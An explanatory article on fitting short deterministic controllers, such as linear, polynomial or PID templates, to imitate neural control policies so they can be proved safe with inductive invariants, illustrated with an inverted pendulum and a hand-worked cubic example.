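# Fitting a short deterministic program to imitate a neural control policy

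## What is being built, and why a network is turned into a program

A neural control policy is a neural network that controls a physical system. Many times a second, it receives measurements of the system and outputs a command, such as a torque, a steering angle or a drug dose. Engineers usually train these networks by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error, mostly in simulation, with a numerical reward for good behavior. The trained networks often work well, but nobody can look at the weights and tell how a network will behave in a situation that never came up in training, which is a serious problem if the system is an aircraft or an infusion pump.

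One remedy is to imitate the network with a short deterministic controller, at most a few lines of code that always return the same action for the same state. An engineer writes the code but leaves its numbers blank, and a search then fills in the numbers that bring its actions as close as possible to the network's. The network is the *teacher* (many papers call it the oracle), and the short controller is the *program*. Engineers hope to prove the program safe with mathematical tools that work poorly on the teacher.

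### An upright pendulum

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) explains the method with an inverted pendulum, a rod that stands on its pivot and falls over unless something keeps correcting it. Its *state* consists of the angle η from upright and the angular velocity ω. The *action* is a single number a, the push the controller applies. A *policy* is any function that takes a state and returns an action, so the network and the program are both policies.

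The digital controller reads the state, picks an action and holds it constant for a short interval (0.01 seconds in the experiments) before reading the state again. To compute the next state, Zhu and colleagues multiply the state's current rate of change by the length of the interval and add the result to the current state. The rate of change depends on the action, so each action affects the next state, which in turn determines the next action. The system and controller connected in this way form the *closed loop*, and one simulated run of it from a start state is a *rollout*.

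The pendulum starts with η and ω each between −20° and 20°. The *unsafe set* contains every state in which η or ω has reached 90° in either direction, which for the angle means the pendulum has fallen.

The program that Zhu and colleagues fitted to their network for this task is one line:

$$a = -12.05\,\eta - 5.87\,\omega$$

The controller's form, θ₁η + θ₂ω, was fixed beforehand, and a random search found the values of θ₁ and θ₂. A program with a fixed form and blanks for numbers is called a *sketch*, or template, and the numbers that fill the blanks are its *parameters*, written θ. A person can read this controller and see that if the pendulum leans to the right and is still moving right, both terms are negative and the controller pushes hard to the left.

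### What a proof of safety has to cover

The pendulum is safe if no rollout from any of the start states ever reaches the unsafe set. Simulation can't establish this, because there are infinitely many start states and a rollout has no last step. Zhu and colleagues tested their controllers on 1000 rollouts of 5000 steps each, or 50 seconds of pendulum time per rollout. Even if none of those rollouts reached the unsafe set, the pendulum could still reach it after 50 seconds or from an untested start state.

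A proof gets around this by induction. It looks for an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains no unsafe state.
- It contains every start state.
- From any state in the set, one step of the closed loop leads to a state that is also in the set.

A rollout that starts in such a set is still in it after one step, and therefore after any number of steps, so only a single step needs checking. The rollout never reaches an unsafe state because the set contains none. Control theorists call a set with the third property forward-invariant.

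Finding an invariant is difficult. The set of all safe states usually fails the third condition. For example, a pendulum at 89° and falling fast is still safe but will be unsafe a moment later. The invariant therefore has to be smaller than the safe region but large enough to contain all the starting states.

Zhu and colleagues describe the candidate set by an inequality E(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state and E is a polynomial with unknown coefficients. The three conditions then become inequalities: E must be positive on every unsafe state, zero or negative on every start state, and never increase from one state to the next. Only the third depends on the controller, because the action affects the next state. If the controller is a line like the one above and the pendulum's equations are also polynomials (Zhu and colleagues replace the trigonometric terms with polynomial approximations), all three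 inequalities are polynomial. Off-the-shelf solvers can handle these, for example by rewriting a polynomial as a sum of squares, which shows that it is never negative. In one set of runs on a pendulum benchmark, the solver needed about 23 seconds on a desktop machine with polynomials of degree 4, but with degree 2 it had found no adequate invariant after two hours.

For a stricter version of the pendulum task, Zhu and colleagues report a teacher network with two hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons. If the layers are fully connected, the network has about 49,000 weights, compared with two in the program. When the network replaces the line, the condition on the next state depends on 440 nonlinear units. It is no longer a polynomial inequality, so the solver can't handle it. Verifiers built for networks existed in 2019, but Zhu and colleagues found them ineffective for a controller that has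 to stay safe indefinitely.

That judgment is seven years old and needs some correction, because tools that verify a network together with the system it controls have improved a good deal, mostly over limited horizons. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) chain together one copy of the network and the dynamics for each time step and bound the states that the chain can reach. They ran six tools on 12 benchmark problems of 10 to 50 steps. At the pendulum's interval, 50 steps would be half a second. Their own tool certified six of the eight problems whose safety specification holds, and no tool certified the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft.

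Approximation errors compound from step to step, as Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vancomycert*, so running such a tool for longer doesn't help much. They obtained a guarantee with no time limit for a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin by supplying the invariant themselves, which is that the drug concentration stays below the toxic limit. They used a proof assistant to prove that this invariant always holds if every dose satisfies one inequality, and an automatic network verifier to check only that inequality. This method depends on a person identifying the invariant.

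The strongest evidence against the 2019 premise comes from Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*. They call finding a forward-invariant set for a given network controller "a well-known hard problem", but they found one for all 45 controllers they tried. Forty of these, for a pendulum and for a pole on a cart, had 128 neurons. The other five, for an aircraft model with six state variables, had 24 neurons, and their proven sets had at most about 0.025% of the volume that domain experts had marked as desirable. Such a small set is of limited use because the guarantee covers only rollouts that start inside it.

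Proving properties of a small neural controller directly is therefore now feasible, which weakens the case for turning the network into a program first. But some of that case remains, because the 440-neuron teacher is more than three times the size of the largest controller in that experiment. A formula with two numbers is also still far easier to verify, and an engineer can read it.

### Resemblance and safety

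The task can now take an exact form. Write π for the teacher and C for the environment, meaning the dynamics together with the start states and the unsafe states. Write H for all the programs that the sketch allows. The program to look for is

$$P^{*} = \underset{P \,\in\, \mathrm{Safe}(C,\,H)}{\arg\min}\; D(\pi, P, C)$$

D measures how far the program's actions lie from the teacher's in that environment. Safe(C, H) is the set of programs in H for which a verifier can prove that the closed loop never reaches an unsafe state. The goal is to find the program closest to the teacher among the safe programs that the sketch allows. (Zhu and colleagues maximize closeness, which is equivalent to minimizing distance.) Defining D requires two important decisions: how to score the difference between two actions, and on which states to score it.

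The formula has two requirements. The program should resemble the teacher, which is a matter of degree, and the closed loop must be safe, which is a yes-or-no condition that doesn't depend on the teacher. A program could therefore match the teacher almost everywhere and still let the pendulum fall when it starts in one corner of the start set, or it could be provably safe and behave nothing like the teacher.

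It follows that a proof about the program does not carry over to the network. The third condition on an invariant concerns the next state under a particular controller, and a different controller produces different next states. The stricter pendulum task shows how much this matters. There a lean of more than 23° already counts as unsafe. Zhu and colleagues found a program for it, with three branches in place of the single line, and proved it safe. The teacher that this program imitates drove the pendulum into the unsafe set in 60 of 1000 rollouts. Anyone who took the proof as a certificate for the network would have been wrong about six times in a hundred. (Zhu and colleagues do recover a guarantee while the network stays in charge, by keeping the program as a runtime backup that takes over when the network's next action would leave the invariant.)

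Although the proof doesn't involve the teacher, there are two reasons for the program to imitate it. First, a program meant to replace the network, or to step in for it, should do what the network does wherever it can. Second, the teacher makes the search easier. Zhu and colleagues wanted a linear controller that keeps the pendulum up while its actions stay between −1 and 1. They couldn't train one directly with reinforcement learning or random search, despite many attempts at tuning. The same algorithms trained networks well, and imitating a network then quickly produced a linear program that met the restriction. So a suitable linear controller existed, and the direct methods had missed it. But this is one experiment on one task, and failing to find good training settings is weak evidence that none exist.

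### What the method needs

The method requires only a few things, the first of which is a teacher network that returns an action when given a state. Nobody has to inspect the network, so the network's architecture and weights don't matter to the search.

The method also needs a way to run the closed loop. A simulator is enough for fitting the program, but the proof needs the system's equations, and how well it applies to the real system depends on their accuracy. The pendulum proof uses a model that advances in discrete time steps and replaces the sines in the real equations with polynomials. Zhu and colleagues allow for some of the mismatch by adding a bounded disturbance to the rate of change, and they note that their simple stepping rule can be a poor approximation when the dynamics are highly nonlinear.

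The last part is the sketch, which a person has to write. Sketches were used in program synthesis, the field that tries to generate code automatically from a description of what the code should do, before they were used in control. They first appeared in StreamBit, a system for programs that shuffle bits, such as encryption routines. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) gave the idea the form that later work adopted. Its language, SKETCH, lets a programmer write ordinary code and put two question marks wherever a detail is hard to get right. In one of the paper's examples, a programmer wants to isolate the rightmost zero in a string of bits x and remembers that the trick has the form ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), but not which constants to use. The synthesizer fills in 0 and 1. In *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, Solar-Lezama explains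 that the programmer contributes the strategy and an automatic procedure works out the low-level details.

In SKETCH, the programmer also supplies a slow but correct version of the code, and the completed sketch must agree with it on every input. Sketches for controllers need a different standard, because a line with two numbers will almost never agree exactly with a network of 440 neurons. The program should instead match the network as closely as possible, while meeting the safety requirement without exception.

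### An example to calculate by hand

The pendulum is too large for pencil and paper. A system with one state variable x and one action u is not:

$$x' = 1.2x + 0.5x^3 + u$$

Here x′ is the state one step after x. The system starts anywhere in [−1, 1], and states with |x| > 2 are unsafe. Without control (u = 0), the state moves away from zero. From x = 1 it goes to 1.7 and then to about 4.5, and even from 0.5 it reaches the unsafe set after four steps.

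The teacher is the policy

$$\pi(x) = -0.5x - 0.5x^3$$

Its cubic term cancels the one in the dynamics, so the closed loop is x′ = 0.7x and the state shrinks toward zero by 30% at each step. The interval [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant because it contains every initial state and no unsafe state, and 0.7x lies in it whenever x does.

This cubic stands in for a network. A real network could not be proved safe in one line, and a teacher this simple would give no practical reason to build a program. But the imitation uses only the teacher's actions, such as π(1) = −1 or π(0.5) = −0.3125, so the teacher's internal structure makes no difference to it.

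The sketch u = θx has one blank, θ. Setting θ = −0.5 reproduces the teacher's linear term. For |x| ≤ 0.2, the program's actions differ from the teacher's by at most 0.004, so it would look nearly perfect in a comparison confined to those states. But starting from x = 1, x goes to 1.2, then 1.704, then about 3.67, which is unsafe. With θ = −2, the program pushes four times as hard as the teacher near zero, making x change sign at every step, but |x| never grows and the program is safe.

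The boundary between safe and unsafe programs is easy to find at this end of the scale. From x = 1, the next state is 1.7 + θ. If θ is above −0.7, the next state exceeds 1, and the state keeps growing by larger steps until the rollout leaves the safe region. For θ between −2.7 and −0.7, the interval [−1, 1] is an inductive invariant, and all of these programs belong to Safe(C, H).

When θ is below −2.7, the interval [−1, 1] is no longer an invariant, but the program may still be safe. With θ = −2.8, the state 1 goes to −1.1, just outside the interval. The wider interval [−1.2, 1.2] meets all three conditions, so this program is also safe, but a verifier that tried only [−1, 1] would have rejected it. The same can happen with the pendulum, where the verifier tries only polynomials up to a chosen degree. If it finds no invariant, the program may be unsafe, or a suitable polynomial may exist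 outside the set it searched.

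## Choosing a template without branches

In the example, every candidate program had the form u = θx, so the search could only return a straight line through the origin. The engineer chooses the template before fitting starts. A template with too few terms may contain no program that resembles the teacher, or none that is safe. Extra terms make the program slower to fit and harder to read, and can make the proof infeasible. The simplest templates compute the action with a single formula. If one formula is inadequate, the engineer can add guards, which are conditions on the state that select one of several formulas.

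### Linear and polynomial templates

A linear template multiplies each of the n state variables by a number and adds the results:

$$u = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots + \theta_n x_n$$

A linear template with no constant term has n parameters, one for each state variable, so the pendulum controller has two. Its action is zero when all the variables are zero, which suits a system that can rest at its target without help. A hovering drone needs steady thrust even at its target, so its template also needs a constant, for n + 1 parameters. Zhu and colleagues include the constant in their linear sketch, although the pendulum programs they print have none. A system with several actuators needs a separate formula for each, so the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of actuators.

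A polynomial template adds products of the variables. The full quadratic template for the pendulum is

$$u = \theta_1 + \theta_2\eta + \theta_3\omega + \theta_4\eta^2 + \theta_5\eta\omega + \theta_6\omega^2$$

With the product ηω, the response to a given velocity can depend on the angle, which is impossible in a linear formula. A full polynomial of degree d contains every product of at most d factors, and the number of its coefficients is

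$$\binom{n+d}{d} = \frac{(n+d)!}{n!\,d!}$$

For two variables and degree 2, this gives the six above. For 16 variables, a linear template with a constant has 17 parameters, a quadratic one has 153 and a cubic one has 969. Even the cubic template is small compared with a network, but a formula with 969 terms is too long for a person to follow.

A cubic polynomial can be a good compromise when there are few variables. In *SINDy-RL*, Zolman, Fasel and colleagues (2024) trained a network to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it, then fitted a cubic to the network's actions. The cubic controlled the pole about as well as the network, with at most 55 parameters instead of 4,674.

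### PID control

Many industrial controllers use a template that looks at recent readings as well as the current one. It works with the error e, the difference between a target value and a sensor reading:

$$u_t = c_1 e_t + c_2 \sum_{j=0}^{4} e_{t-j} + c_3\,(e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up recent errors, so it can correct a small error that persists. The derivative term responds to the change since the last reading and damps the motion. The terms' initials give PID control its name. The template has three parameters, or four if the target is also left blank.

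*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) used this template for a simulated race car, with the integral taken over the last five readings. The fitted steering program for one track reads the car's offset from the middle of the track and has a target of 0. Its coefficients are 0.97 for the proportional term, 0.05 for the integral term and 49.98 for the derivative term. If the car has stayed at an offset of 0.1 for five readings, the proportional term contributes about −0.1 and the integral term −0.025. If the car has just drifted from 0.09 to 0.10, the derivative term contributes about −0.5. The program therefore responds far more to sideways movement than to position.

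PID is a restricted linear template. Multiplying out the steering program gives 51.00 times the current error, −49.93 times the previous one and 0.05 times each of the three before that. A linear template over the same five readings would have five free numbers, but the PID form constrains them so that only three are free. The pendulum program is also close to PID form because ω is the rate of change of η, so its two terms are a proportional and a derivative term.

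Memory makes the proof harder. An inductive invariant requires the current state to determine the next one, but a PID action also depends on old readings. The verifier therefore has to treat those readings as extra state variables, four more per sensor for the race car.

### An exact fit

The example's teacher is π(x) = −0.5x − 0.5x³, which no linear program u = θx can match, even with more data or a better search. The difference between the program and the teacher is (θ + 0.5)x + 0.5x³, which is zero at no more than three states. With θ = −1, for instance, they give the same output at x = −1, 0 and 1 but differ by up to 0.19 between those states.

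A full cubic in one variable has four terms: a constant, x, x² and x³. The teacher's action at −x is always the opposite of its action at x. A constant and an x² term would break this symmetry, so the engineer can leave them out:

$$u = \theta_1 x + \theta_2 x^3$$

Two of the teacher's actions now determine θ₁ and θ₂. The action π(1) = −1 gives θ₁ + θ₂ = −1, and π(0.5) = −0.3125 gives 0.5θ₁ + 0.125θ₂ = −0.3125. The only solution is θ₁ = θ₂ = −0.5. With these values, the program gives the same action as the teacher at every state, and its closed loop is x′ = 0.7x.

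A real network will almost never fit the template exactly like this, but the symmetry argument still applies. A pendulum that leans left is the mirror image of one that leans right, so a cubic template for it can drop the constant and all quadratic terms, leaving six of its ten parameters.

### Degree and the proof

The third condition on an invariant compares E at the next state with E at the current one. *PRoTECT* (2024), a tool that searches for such functions, uses the condition in the form B(f(x)) ≤ B(x), where B corresponds to E and f is the closed loop. The verifier substitutes the closed-loop equations into the invariant's polynomial, which multiplies their degrees. If E has degree 4, the condition has degree 4 for a linear loop, 8 for a quadratic loop and 12 for a cubic one.

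The degree of the loop depends on both the system and the program. If the dynamics simply add the action to the other terms, the loop normally has the larger of the two degrees. A cubic program therefore triples the degree of the condition when the system is linear, but does not raise it when the system is already cubic.

A higher degree takes more computation because of how solvers prove that a polynomial is never negative. To write a polynomial of degree 2m in n variables as a sum of squares, the solver searches for a symmetric matrix with C(n+m, m) rows, one for every product of at most m variables. *Computing Invariant Reachable Sets through Sum-of-Squares Programming* (2026) identifies the growth of this matrix as the main obstacle to using the method on larger systems. The table gives the matrix's size for an invariant of degree 4 with no terms left out.

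| State variables | Parameters, linear program with constant | Parameters, cubic program | Matrix rows, linear loop | Matrix rows, cubic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 28 |
| 4 | 5 | 35 | 15 | 210 |
| 8 | 9 | 165 | 45 | 3,003 |
| 16 | 17 | 969 | 153 | 74,613 |

With 16 variables, the matrix for the cubic loop has about 2.8 billion independent entries, and the matrix for the linear loop has fewer than 12,000. *DSOS and SDSOS Optimization* (2017) describes a problem with 879,801 entries as well beyond what solvers could then handle. At the time, solvers could handle only roughly a dozen variables in problems of degree 4 or 6 without special structure.

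The 2017 paper reduces the computation by restricting the matrix to special forms that faster solvers can handle, although the restricted search can miss a proof that the full search would find. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) replaces one high-degree polynomial with several of lower degree, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of polynomials. The basic pattern remains even with these methods, which is a strong reason to try a linear program first for a system with many variables.

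The small example shows an exception. Let E(x) = x² − 1, which is zero or negative exactly on [−1, 1]. For the cubic program, whose loop maps x to 0.7x, E changes by 0.49x² − x² = −0.51x² in one step. This change is never positive, which completes the proof.

Now take the linear program u = −1.2x, which is also safe. It cancels the linear part of the dynamics and leaves the loop x′ = 0.5x³. The change in E is 0.25x⁶ − x², which has degree 6 and becomes positive once |x| exceeds about 1.41. The condition therefore holds only on part of the state space, and the verifier has to build that restriction into the proof. It can do so with the identity

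$$x^2 - 0.25x^6 = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x^4\right)\left(2 - x^2\right)$$

The first factor is a sum of squares, and the second is nonnegative whenever x² ≤ 2, which includes all of [−1, 1]. Sum-of-squares tools search for multipliers like the first factor automatically. Here the program with more terms has the easier proof because its cubic term cancels the one in the dynamics. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the closed loop and not only on the program.

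### Variables, scaling and small terms

Leaving out a variable is often the most effective way to shrink a template. Dropping one of 16 variables removes 153 coefficients from a full cubic. The race car has 29 sensors, but the steering program uses only one of them and the acceleration program printed with it uses two.

The form of a variable matters too. Zolman and colleagues described the pole's angle by its cosine and sine, so that the inputs do not jump when the pole completes a full turn. This gave them five variables instead of four and made some terms redundant, because cos² + sin² is always 1. Different sets of coefficients can therefore describe the same policy, so a reader should not attach much meaning to any single coefficient.

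People used to choose the terms themselves, but a language model can now do part of this work. In *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote lists of features for simulated robots, each a short formula computed from the state and the time. For walking robots, the features can include sines and cosines of the elapsed time, which give the gait a rhythm. A random search then fitted the weights on the features. The search maximized reward rather than imitating a teacher, but as with a sketch, one step set the program's form and another fitted its numbers.

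The variables should be on a similar scale before the search starts. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, give the example of one variable that ranges from 90 to 100 and another that ranges from −1 to 1. Changing the first variable's weight by 0.01 moves the action by nearly 1, while the same change to the second weight moves it by at most 0.01. A search that perturbs all weights equally will therefore be barely sensitive to the second variable. The usual remedy is to subtract each variable's mean and divide by its standard deviation.

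Mania and colleagues could not train a linear policy for a simulated humanoid without scaling. For a one-legged hopper, scaling cut the number of practice runs needed from about 89,000 to about 3,000. It doesn't always help, since a simulated swimmer needed 427 runs with scaling and only 100 without. Mania and colleagues were searching for high reward, while Zhu and colleagues imitate a network, but both perturb their parameters in the same way, so the same reasoning applies.

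If the template has a constant term, scaling does not enlarge the set of possible programs. The scaled term θ(x − μ)/σ equals (θ/σ)x minus the constant θμ/σ, so the engineer can convert the fitted program back to the original units before the proof. The mean μ and deviation σ must be fixed by then, because a program that keeps updating them is not a fixed function of the state. Averages are unreliable when bad candidate programs let the state grow without limit, and Mania and colleagues found scaling impractical on one task for this reason. Dividing each variable by a fixed bound, such as the edge of the safe region, avoids the problem.

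Some of the coefficients the search finds may be close to zero. A common procedure deletes every term whose coefficient is below a threshold, refits the rest and repeats. This makes sense only after scaling, because the size of a coefficient depends on the units. In the same program, the coefficient of the pendulum's angle is −12.05 if the angle is in radians and −0.21 if it is in degrees. Changing from radians to degrees shrinks the coefficient of a cubic term in the angle by a factor of about 188,000.

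The procedure does not always produce a short formula. When Zolman and colleagues used it on their cubic policies, most of the terms remained. It can also make a policy unsafe if the engineer judges a term by its effect on a narrow set of states. In the example, the cubic term has little effect near zero, but deleting it leaves u = −0.5x, which is unsafe from x = 1. The engineer has to repeat the proof after any deletion.

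### Clipping the action

A formula can output a command larger than the actuator can carry out. Verma and colleagues proved that the magnitude of their steering command stays below 101.08 for reasonable sensor readings, but the simulator clips every command to a much smaller fixed range. Ahmed and colleagues include the clipping in the controller itself, which computes a weighted sum of features and then clips it to the permitted torques.

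A proof that relies on polynomials no longer applies once the action is clipped, because a clipped action follows the formula up to the limit and stays constant beyond it, and no single polynomial has that shape. For example, the sum-of-squares method in *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) assumes that the next state is a polynomial function of the current one.

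The simplest solution is to also prove that the program's action stays within the actuator's range everywhere in the invariant, so it is never clipped. The cubic program meets this condition for an actuator limited to [−1, 1], because on the interval [−1, 1] its action has magnitude 1 at the endpoints and less everywhere else. If the action exceeds the actuator's range somewhere in the invariant, the verifier can treat the clipped and unclipped regions as separate cases, each with its own polynomial. One actuator has three cases (at the lower limit, in between and at the upper limit), so m actuators can have up to 3ᵐ combinations.

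A proof that ignores the actuator's limit can be wrong. Suppose the actuator in the example can push with a strength of at most 0.6. Without that limit, the cubic program would take the state from x = 1 to 0.7. With it, the state goes to 1.1, then to about 1.39 and then to 2.39, which is unsafe. No other program could prevent this, because holding the state at 1 takes a push of at least 0.7.

Limits on the network's actions also affect the fit, because clipping creates sharp corners that a low-degree polynomial follows poorly. Zolman and colleagues therefore clipped the actions to between −5 and 5 when they collected data for the fit, and applied the real limits only when the program ran. They advise against removing the bound entirely, because extreme values can make the polynomial needlessly complicated. The method still struggled with a network that rotates a cylinder in a flow to reduce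 its drag, because that network's actions are almost always at one limit or the other. The network cut drag by 8.7%, while the cubic polynomial fitted to it cut drag by only 3.7%.

### Is a linear program enough for safety?

Zhu and colleagues used the linear template with a constant for all 15 of their benchmarks, which have between 2 and 18 state variables. For the largest, this template has 19 parameters, while a full cubic would have 1,330. They justify the choice by hypothesizing that safety may require less expressive power than good performance. For example, a robot with a linear policy might walk badly but still avoid falling over.

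Their evidence for this comes from Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), who trained a simulated walker that sometimes started flat on the ground in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*. With a linear policy, the walker learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than with a richer policy. This supports the hypothesis only by analogy, because getting up earned the walker reward, and nobody tried to prove that it would never enter an unsafe state.

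The benchmarks of Zhu and colleagues are a more direct test. In 11 of the 15, a single linear formula was enough to prove safety. Seven of these were easy, because the network also had no failures in 1000 simulated runs. The other four are more impressive. In the 18-variable benchmark, for example, the network failed in 371 of 1000 runs, but the linear program was provably safe. The programs also took longer than the networks to bring the system to a steady state, as the hypothesis suggests.

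In the remaining four benchmarks, the method used two to four linear formulas joined by guards, and Zhu and colleagues write that a single linear controller was "insufficient to guarantee safety". A safe linear program may still exist for these tasks, because the method splits the start states whenever the verifier finds no invariant, and that failure may come from an unlucky fit or an invariant of too low a degree. The method used four formulas for a line of four cars but only one for a line of eight, so the number of formulas is a poor measure of how much expressive power a task requires. Zhu and colleagues did not report trying a single quadratic or cubic formula on these four benchmarks.

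The small example shows that the hypothesis can fail. With starts in [−1, 1], many linear programs are safe, but none is safe if the system can start anywhere in [−3, 3] and everything outside that interval is unsafe. From x = 3, the next state is 3(1.2 + θ) + 13.5, which is at most 3 only if θ ≤ −4.7. From x = 1.5, the next state is 1.5(1.2 + θ) + 1.69, which is at least −3 only if θ is above about −4.33. No value of θ satisfies both conditions. Adding a constant to the template doesn't help, because a constant that loosens the condition at 3 or 1.5 tightens the matching condition at −3 or −1.5 by the same amount. The cubic program is still safe, since 0.7x stays inside the interval. A linear template is a sensible first attempt, but whether it is enough depends on how large a region the program has to keep safe and how nonlinear the system is within it.

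## Defining the distance between program and network

In the example, a range of values of θ gives a safe program, and the distance D determines which of them the search returns. Several definitions of D are reasonable, and they lead to different programs even with only one parameter to fit.

### Action differences along a rollout

Zhu and colleagues run the candidate program P from a start state and record the rollout s₀, s₁, …, s_T. At each of these states they query the network π for its action and score the program:

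$$d(s_t) = \begin{cases} -\,(P(s_t) - \pi(s_t))^2 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is safe} \\ -\,\text{MAX} & \text{if } s_t \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

MAX is a large constant. The search looks for the parameters with the highest total score, averaged over many rollouts. A program that copies the network exactly and stays safe scores zero, and any other program scores less. (The states here come from the program's own rollouts. Which states to use is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

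This formula appears in the overview of the 2019 paper. In the detailed description of the algorithm, Zhu and colleagues use the norm ‖P(s) − π(s)‖ instead of the square. For a single action, the norm is the absolute difference.

The plain and squared norms can rank programs differently. Suppose one program is off by 0.1 at each of ten states, while another is off by 1 at one state and exact at the other nine. The absolute differences add up to 1 for both programs, but the squares add up to 0.1 for the first and 1 for the second, so the squared norm favors the program that is slightly wrong everywhere. The plain norm penalizes a few large errors less. This helps if the network behaves oddly in a few states and the program shouldn't copy it, but it's dangerous if the system needs a strong control action in those states.

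If there are several actuators, the engineer also has to put their actions on a common scale, because an error of one newton and an error of one radian are not comparable.

### Average error and worst error

Suppose the states are spread evenly over [−1, 1]. The difference between the program u = θx and the teacher is

$$e(x) = (\theta + 0.5)\,x + 0.5x^3$$

Write c for θ + 0.5. The averages of x², x⁴ and x⁶ over the interval are 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7, so the mean squared error is

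$$\frac{c^2}{3} + \frac{c}{5} + \frac{1}{28}$$

Its derivative, 2c/3 + 1/5, is zero at c = −0.3, which gives θ = −0.8. The error is largest at x = ±1, where its magnitude is 0.2.

To find the θ that minimizes the worst error instead, let k = −c, so that e(x) = 0.5x³ − kx. By symmetry, we only need to consider x between 0 and 1. The error starts at zero, falls to a low point of −(2k/3)^{3/2} at x = √(2k/3), and then rises to 0.5 − k at x = 1. A larger k makes the low point deeper and the end value smaller, so the worst error is smallest when the two are equal in size. This happens at k = 0.375, which gives θ = −0.875. The error is then −0.125 at x = 0.5 and 0.125 at x = 1.

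Minimizing the mean absolute error gives a third answer, θ = −0.75. The error changes sign at x = √(2k), and the mean absolute error is smallest when the values of x below that point have the same sum as the values above it, which requires 2k = 1/2.

| Objective | θ | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Worst error | Next state from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | −0.75 | 0.063 | 0.0065 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
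| Mean squared error | −0.8 | 0.065 | 0.0057 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Worst error | −0.875 | 0.078 | 0.0076 | 0.125 | 0.825 |

All three programs are safe, but the more weight the objective gives to large errors, the further the program is from the boundary at θ = −0.7. This is because the teacher's cubic term matters most at the ends of the interval, where a weak push is also most dangerous. In another system, the largest errors might occur where they do no harm, and the worst-case fit would then reduce accuracy elsewhere without making the program safer.

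### The penalty for unsafe states

In an unsafe state, MAX replaces the action difference, so it must be larger than any difference that could occur there. With θ = −0.5, the rollout from x = 1 reaches about 3.67, where the squared difference from the teacher is about 608. If MAX were 100, the program would score better at that state than if the state counted as safe.

A constant penalty also does not apply to near misses. The program with θ = −0.69 is unsafe, but from x = 1 the state takes six steps to pass 2, so a five-step rollout incurs no penalty. The penalty makes a safe result more likely, but the verifier still has to check the result.

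The penalty can also make the program a worse copy of the network in the states it visits most, in exchange for safety in states it rarely visits. A working controller keeps the system near its target, so most states in a long rollout are close to zero. On states spread evenly over [−0.2, 0.2], the least-squares fit is θ = −0.512, which is almost perfect there but unsafe from x = 1. If a few rollouts start at x = 1, a large enough penalty lowers θ to about −0.7, which raises the error at x = 0.2 from 0.0016 to 0.036.

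Zhu and colleagues saw a similar effect in Oscillator, their 18-variable benchmark. As a runtime backup, the program overrode the network 93,703 times in five million decisions. Only 74% of these corrections prevented an unsafe action, so about 24,000 were unnecessary. The researchers attribute this to the penalty, which made the search favor safety over closeness to the network because the network made so many unsafe decisions.

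The explanation is plausible, but an invariant that is too small also causes unnecessary corrections, because the proven invariant determines when the backup takes over. In a set of pendulum runs, raising the degree of the invariant from 4 to 8 cut corrections from 40,542 to 30,787. Zhu and colleagues report no comparison with a smaller penalty on Oscillator, so it isn't clear how much each cause contributed. Some conflict was unavoidable, because a faithful copy of a network that fails in 37% of its runs would also be unsafe.

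A graded penalty interferes less with imitation. Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, predict the next state and penalize it in proportion to how far it crosses a line drawn slightly inside the safe region. Actions that stay clear of the line receive no penalty, so the objective for them is imitation alone. Their teacher flew a simulated drone around a circle that touched the edge of the unsafe region. The imitator followed the circle closely on the far side and moved off it near the edge, while the versions without the penalty entered the unsafe region. The width of the margin between the line and the edge matters, and they chose it by trial.

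### What a wrong action costs

Objectives based on action differences treat an error of 0.2 the same in every safe state, although its effect may range from harmless to disastrous depending on the state. The same problem arises with discrete actions, such as left, right and stay in a video game. The simplest measure for these is action agreement, the share of states in which the program and the network choose the same action.

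*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) constructs a task in which the program that agrees with the teacher more often earns less reward. The teacher earns a reward of T in a run of T steps. A program that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in a share of states that shrinks toward zero as T grows, but it earns nothing. A program that always goes right disagrees in a substantial share of states, yet earns within 1 of the teacher's reward.

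The VIPER method uses the teacher's value function to avoid this. V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the expected total if the first action is a and the teacher acts from then on. The loss from the program's action is therefore V(s) − Q(s, P(s)). The sum of these losses over the program's own rollouts equals, on average, the difference between the teacher's total reward and the program's.

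VIPER fits decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. To keep the standard tree-fitting algorithm, Bastani and colleagues don't minimize this cost directly. They give each state the weight

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$$

which is the cost of the worst possible action, and draw training states in proportion to it. States in which any action will do nearly vanish from the training data, while states in which one mistake loses the game appear often. The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of trees fitted without the weights. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed that even these trees do not achieve the best possible tradeoff between size and performance.

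The weight requires discrete actions for two reasons. Computing it requires a minimum over every possible action, which is simple for three actions but becomes a search problem for a continuous range. The weight also multiplies a yes-or-no error, which records only whether the program's action matches the network's. A program with continuous actions almost never outputs exactly the same number as the network, so nearly every state would count as wrong.

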